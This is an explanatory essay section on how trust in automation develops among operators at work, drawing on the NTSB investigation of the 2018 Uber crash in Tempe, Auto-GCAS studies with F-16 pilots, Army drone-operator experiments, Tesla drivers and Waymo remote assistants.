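Failures at work can be fatal, whereas the team in the grocery experiment lost four points when the robot dropped an object. Operators also have more training than most experimental participants and may spend years with one system, so their trust may develop differently. The most detailed evidence on operators at work comes from the investigation of a fatal crash and from research on fighter pilots. There is much less public evidence on trust among people who assist robotaxis remotely.

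### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The timeline below follows *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras.

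| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The safety driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the label repeatedly between "other" and vehicle, then to bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
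| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle directly ahead, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Uber's autonomous car hit a woman at 39 miles per hour. The car's behaviour, its interface and the company's supervision of the driver all failed, and each failure had a different remedy.

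The software detected the woman early but could not predict her path. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it treated her as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber had also limited what the car could do in an emergency. If avoiding a crash required very hard braking, the software delayed that braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the driver a chance to take over. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. If the hazard remained after the delay and the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, the car would not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

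The Volvo that Uber modified came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them without the driver's help, and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

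The interface gave no alert when the software began a one-second suppression of braking. A tablet showed the route and the car's movement, and the driver could use it to log unusual events. The only alert about the woman came 0.2 seconds before impact. About 19 minutes earlier, the driver had taken control three seconds after an alert that the automation was disengaging, so she could respond to a timely alert. But an alert at the start of the suppression would have given her only 1.2 seconds before impact. In Volvo's simulation, its collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, still less than the three seconds the driver had needed earlier. An earlier warning might have reduced the car's speed, but automatic braking would probably have reduced it more.

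The driver looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash. But the tablet recorded no interaction at that time, and her video streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

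Uber banned phones and had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody can tell how many checks it took to find those 18. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber had also removed the second employee from its test cars that autumn. That person's job was to log events on a laptop, but they might also have seen the hazard or objected to the driver watching the television show.

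### Did the driver trust the car too much?

The NTSB describes the driver's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. This fits the laboratory finding that people with other things to do watch a system less closely when it rarely fails. The driver had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had completed it about 50,000 times. She could learn little from her own trips about a fault that might cause a death once in tens of thousands of runs.

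But the investigation did not measure her trust. A driver might consider a car unreliable and still watch television because the work is dull or nobody checks. She might also trust the interface to alert her whenever she needs to act, without trusting the car's driving. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to complacency as an explanation applies here, since the main evidence for complacency is the inattention it is supposed to explain.

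Investigators could identify useful remedies without knowing what the operator thought of the car. By December 2018, when Uber resumed testing, it had stopped suppressing emergency braking, left Volvo's safety systems switched on and put a second person back in the car. It also began monitoring drivers' attention as they worked. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version of the software recognised the woman who was hit as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. These changes support the view that designers should work directly on how drivers behave and how well driver and car perform together, although a measure of trust might have shown which other drivers were likely to stop watching the road.

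### Fighter pilots and automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who have become disoriented or lost consciousness, and an unconscious pilot could not respond to a warning. Pilots can switch the system off, so they need to trust it enough to leave it on.

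Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 experimental test pilots about what had shaped their trust in the system. The most important factor was that it rarely intervened when it wasn't needed. To achieve this, its designers had asked pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort, then worked out how late the system could wait and still clear the ground. The time between the pilots' limit and the last possible moment is the "nuisance budget". For example, if a pilot's limit is 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, an automatic pull-up one second before that moment is acceptable, but one three seconds before it feels like interference.

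Needless interventions matter especially when real emergencies are rare. Suppose a fleet flies a million hours and ten aircraft come close to hitting the ground. If the system saves all ten but also intervenes needlessly once every 10,000 hours, only ten of its 110 interventions are needed. If it intervenes needlessly once in a million hours, ten of 11 are needed. Pilots can tell each other about a needless pull-up but may not survive the system's failure to act, so needless pull-ups will tend to be overrepresented among the errors they hear about.

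The test pilots also trusted the system because they had seen it work in flight tests and because its pull-up resembled the manoeuvre they had learned in training. Two arrowheads on the head-up display, which projects information into the pilot's forward view, move together as an automatic pull-up approaches. Pilots said these helped them anticipate what the system would do. In Lee and See's terms, their trust rested on performance and process, and both the system's behaviour and its display contributed to it.

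But the arrowheads could encourage overtrust. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use them to judge how close to the ground they can fly, and take risks they would not take without the system. The researchers designed the interviews to find reasons for trust and distrust, not to test whether pilots flew differently. Test pilots also know far more than most users about how a system was developed, so their views may not represent those of pilots who receive the finished product.

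*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots from the first year of a planned four-year study of the system in ordinary service. The researchers judged that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. Its reliable performance, including saving lives, informed their trust. *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, an article from Wright-Patterson AFB, which was involved in the research, mentions the first F-16 that the system was credited with saving, in Syria. Hearing of such a save can inform the trust of pilots who have never experienced an activation, much as gossip affected responses to warnings in the laboratory.

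The pilots remained sceptical and attributed the system's faults to hardware. Ho and colleagues treat both responses as part of how appropriate trust developed. Blaming hardware can be a good example of component-specific trust, since a broken sensor on one aircraft is little reason to doubt the software on the others. If the software is at fault, however, pilots may wrongly expect a repair to one aircraft to solve a problem that affects the whole fleet. The study also found that the arrowheads could change how pilots fly in operations, which makes the earlier worry about overtrust more serious.

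*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) reports a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots. Pilots' opinions of how useful the system was were strongly related to their use of it and moderately related to how easy they found it to use. A single survey can't show whether believing the system useful led pilots to use it or using it convinced them that it was useful. Usefulness is also not the same as trust, since a pilot may find a system useful and still doubt that it will work every time.

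Pilots may tolerate few errors from automation. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, report one pilot's view that a single mistake by the automation would probably lead pilots to switch it off and lose its protection. This was one person's prediction, and the pilots in the field study had kept their trust despite some faults. If pilots did switch the system off, they would no longer see its successes, as happened with the pumps in the dairy.

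Uber and the designers of Auto-GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system for aircraft, both delayed automatic action to avoid false alarms. Auto-GCAS waits only while the aircraft can still clear the ground, then manoeuvres hard. Uber's car waited a fixed one second and relied on the driver to notice the danger without an alert. A low rate of false alarms is therefore a good reason to trust a system only if the delay leaves it enough time to act.

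### Twenty-two drone operators

The US Army has tested whether its drone operators respond to an aid's reliability as laboratory participants do. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues put 22 trained operators in the Army's mission simulator for an hour. Their main task was to search a busy civilian area for an important target. They also tested an aid that reported armoured vehicles, and had to confirm or reject each report. The aid was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the rest.

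Wilson and colleagues found that the groups did not differ significantly on either of two trust questionnaires, including the Jian scale. They had expected a difference of one standard deviation but found less than 0.2. In the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, by contrast, the same difference in reliability changed trust by 25 points out of 100.

The result may have been weaker because the aid was a secondary part of the mission and operators paid it little attention. An hour may also have provided too few reports for operators to notice the difference in accuracy. If the aid gave 20 reports, the less accurate version would have been wrong about six times and the better one about twice, and an operator busy with another search could miss that difference. In the picture-recognition experiment, by contrast, people learned the answer after every trial and had nothing else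 to do.

The study was also too small to show that accuracy made no difference. Wilson and colleagues had planned for 34 operators, but the pandemic disrupted recruitment. With 11 in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 1.25 standard deviations or more. The result for the second questionnaire is compatible with a true difference of up to 0.9 standard deviations in favour of the more accurate aid.

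Answers to two individual questions did differ. Operators with the more accurate aid thought it analysed problems more consistently, and were more willing to believe it over themselves when they were uncertain. These answers suggest that some operators noticed the difference in accuracy, even though their overall trust scores did not reflect it. But when a study includes many questions, a few will often show differences by chance.

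Fatigue may also have affected how operators responded, since all of them took part in the evening, most after a working day of more than 12 hours. In a further analysis, the gap in trust between the accurate and inaccurate aids was 5.02 points among the most tired operators, 1.38 among the moderately tired and 0.41 among the least tired. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired people become more sensitive to a system's errors because monitoring it takes effort they would rather put into their main task. This is plausible, but the analysis divided 22 people into six groups, averaging fewer than four each, so one or two unusual operators could have produced the pattern.

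Other trained operators have also responded only weakly to differences between machines. The Army aviators studied by Ranes and colleagues used automation that was 70% reliable about as much as automation that was 90% reliable. The fighter pilots in the simulation described by Dolan did not trust properly working uncrewed aircraft significantly less when another aircraft made an error. Training may make people slower to change their minds, but all three studies were small and none compared trained operators with novices on the same task.

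### Drivers in their own cars

Owners of partly automated cars face real risk but usually have no special training. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, a 2026 article drawing on *New York Times* reporting, describes experts' concern that drivers pay less attention as these systems improve. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, for example, can steer the car through a journey, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

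One tester expects a driving system to make an error eventually, perhaps after 500 or 1,000 miles. A driver who covers 1,000 miles a month might then see one or two errors a month. Laboratory aids that are 70% or 90% reliable fail about once in every three to ten trials, so participants have many more opportunities to learn from the aid's errors and are less likely to be surprised by one.

A crash described in the article shows why investigators need to know more than whether a driver trusted the car. Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used Tesla's system for years, wrongly assumed it was on, bent down to pick up his phone and drifted into oncoming traffic. The immediate problem was confusion about who had control, even though his later comment that he had felt no worry when using the automation at low speed sounds like overtrust. A clearer display might have prevented the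 crash, but a more reliable system would not have.

Another driver, aged 72, has trouble seeing at night and says that her Tesla stopped her from hitting a pedestrian. The dairy experiments would predict that people with little confidence in their own driving depend more on automation. She may be safer with the system than without it, but her poor eyesight also makes her less able to catch its mistakes. Even if her trust exactly matched the car's reliability, she and the car together could still be unsafe.

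These cases can't show how often drivers stop paying attention. Naturalistic studies measure this by recording ordinary driving for weeks or months, usually with cameras in people's cars. The camera in the Tempe car made a similar recording, but of only one driver on one trip. In the cruise-control study by Beggiato and colleagues, drivers' trust soon levelled off. To link such a change in trust to safety, researchers would have to measure trust and record glances in the same drivers, both with the automation on and in similar traffic with it off. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether drivers looked at their phones more because they trusted the car, because the roads were easy or out of old habit.

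### Remote assistants

Unlike safety drivers, remote assistants usually see a vehicle only after it requests help. Waymo has one assistant for about 43 robotaxis, so if the whole fleet were running and assistants never took a break, each vehicle could use an average of 1.4 minutes of an assistant's time per hour. If each request takes two minutes, the queue will keep growing when vehicles send requests more often than once every 86 minutes on average.

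The clearest documented failure of advice is the school-bus case reported by Senator Markey's office, in which an assistant gave a Waymo vehicle wrong information and the vehicle did not reject it. The assistant may have misread a clear picture, which would call for training; seen a poor picture, which would call for a better interface; or answered a badly framed question, which would call for a change to the vehicle's software.

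An assistant may also rely on the vehicle to catch a bad answer while the vehicle relies on the assistant to interpret the scene. Suppose one in 100 of the assistants' answers is wrong, and vehicles reject nine in ten of the wrong answers. Then one answer in 1,000 is both wrong and accepted. If the assistants' error rate doubles because they expect the vehicle to check and so take less care, the figure rises to one in 500. This resembles the false confirmation between two survey drones, except that one of the sources is a person.

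Waymo's account and the senator's report describe what assistants do and how many there are, but not how much they trust the vehicles. Nobody seems to have published measurements of assistants' trust during commercial service. The school-bus case therefore can't show whether the assistant trusted the vehicle too much, too little or about right.

### What carries over, and what companies could publish

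The laboratory finding that false alarms reduce trust holds up best among operators at work. Test pilots ranked the rarity of needless interventions as their top reason for trusting the system, and engineers in two industries delayed automatic action to avoid such interventions. Pilots also trusted the system more when they could see it perform reliably in flight tests or knew that it had saved lives. The Tempe crash is consistent with the finding that people monitor reliable systems less, but one driver's conduct can't show that trust was the cause.

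Laboratory results are a weaker guide to how quickly trust changes. Participants who do one task and learn the right answer after every trial can notice an aid's errors within minutes. Operators at work may have other tasks, rarely learn the right answer and use machines that fail far less often. Experiments with frequent failures may therefore exaggerate how closely operators' trust will follow a change in a machine's reliability, and they provide little evidence of whether operators would be ready for a failure that comes once a year.

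Companies already hold much of the data needed to test whether laboratory findings hold for operators at work. Those that employ safety drivers could publish how many hours of recordings they review, what share of the time drivers look away and how that share changes with months of experience. Uber's figure of 18 violations is uninformative without the number of checks.

For remote assistance, the most useful figures would be:

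- the number of requests per vehicle-hour, and how many wait more than a minute or more than five
- how often assistants' answers are right or wrong, and how often vehicles accept each kind
- how often a vehicle should have asked for help but carried on

Small audits would not be enough. If a company checks 300 answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, which would mean 100 wrong answers a day at 10,000 daily requests. Companies could also test whether assistants become less careful over a shift by adding recorded scenes with known answers to the assistants' queue. These scenes would not be connected to a moving vehicle.

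None of these records would measure trust by itself, so companies could also ask assistants to estimate how often vehicles request help when they should and how often vehicles reject a wrong answer. They could then compare the estimates with audited rates. Repeating the questions after a software update or a publicised crash would show whether trust changed because the vehicles had changed or only because of the news.
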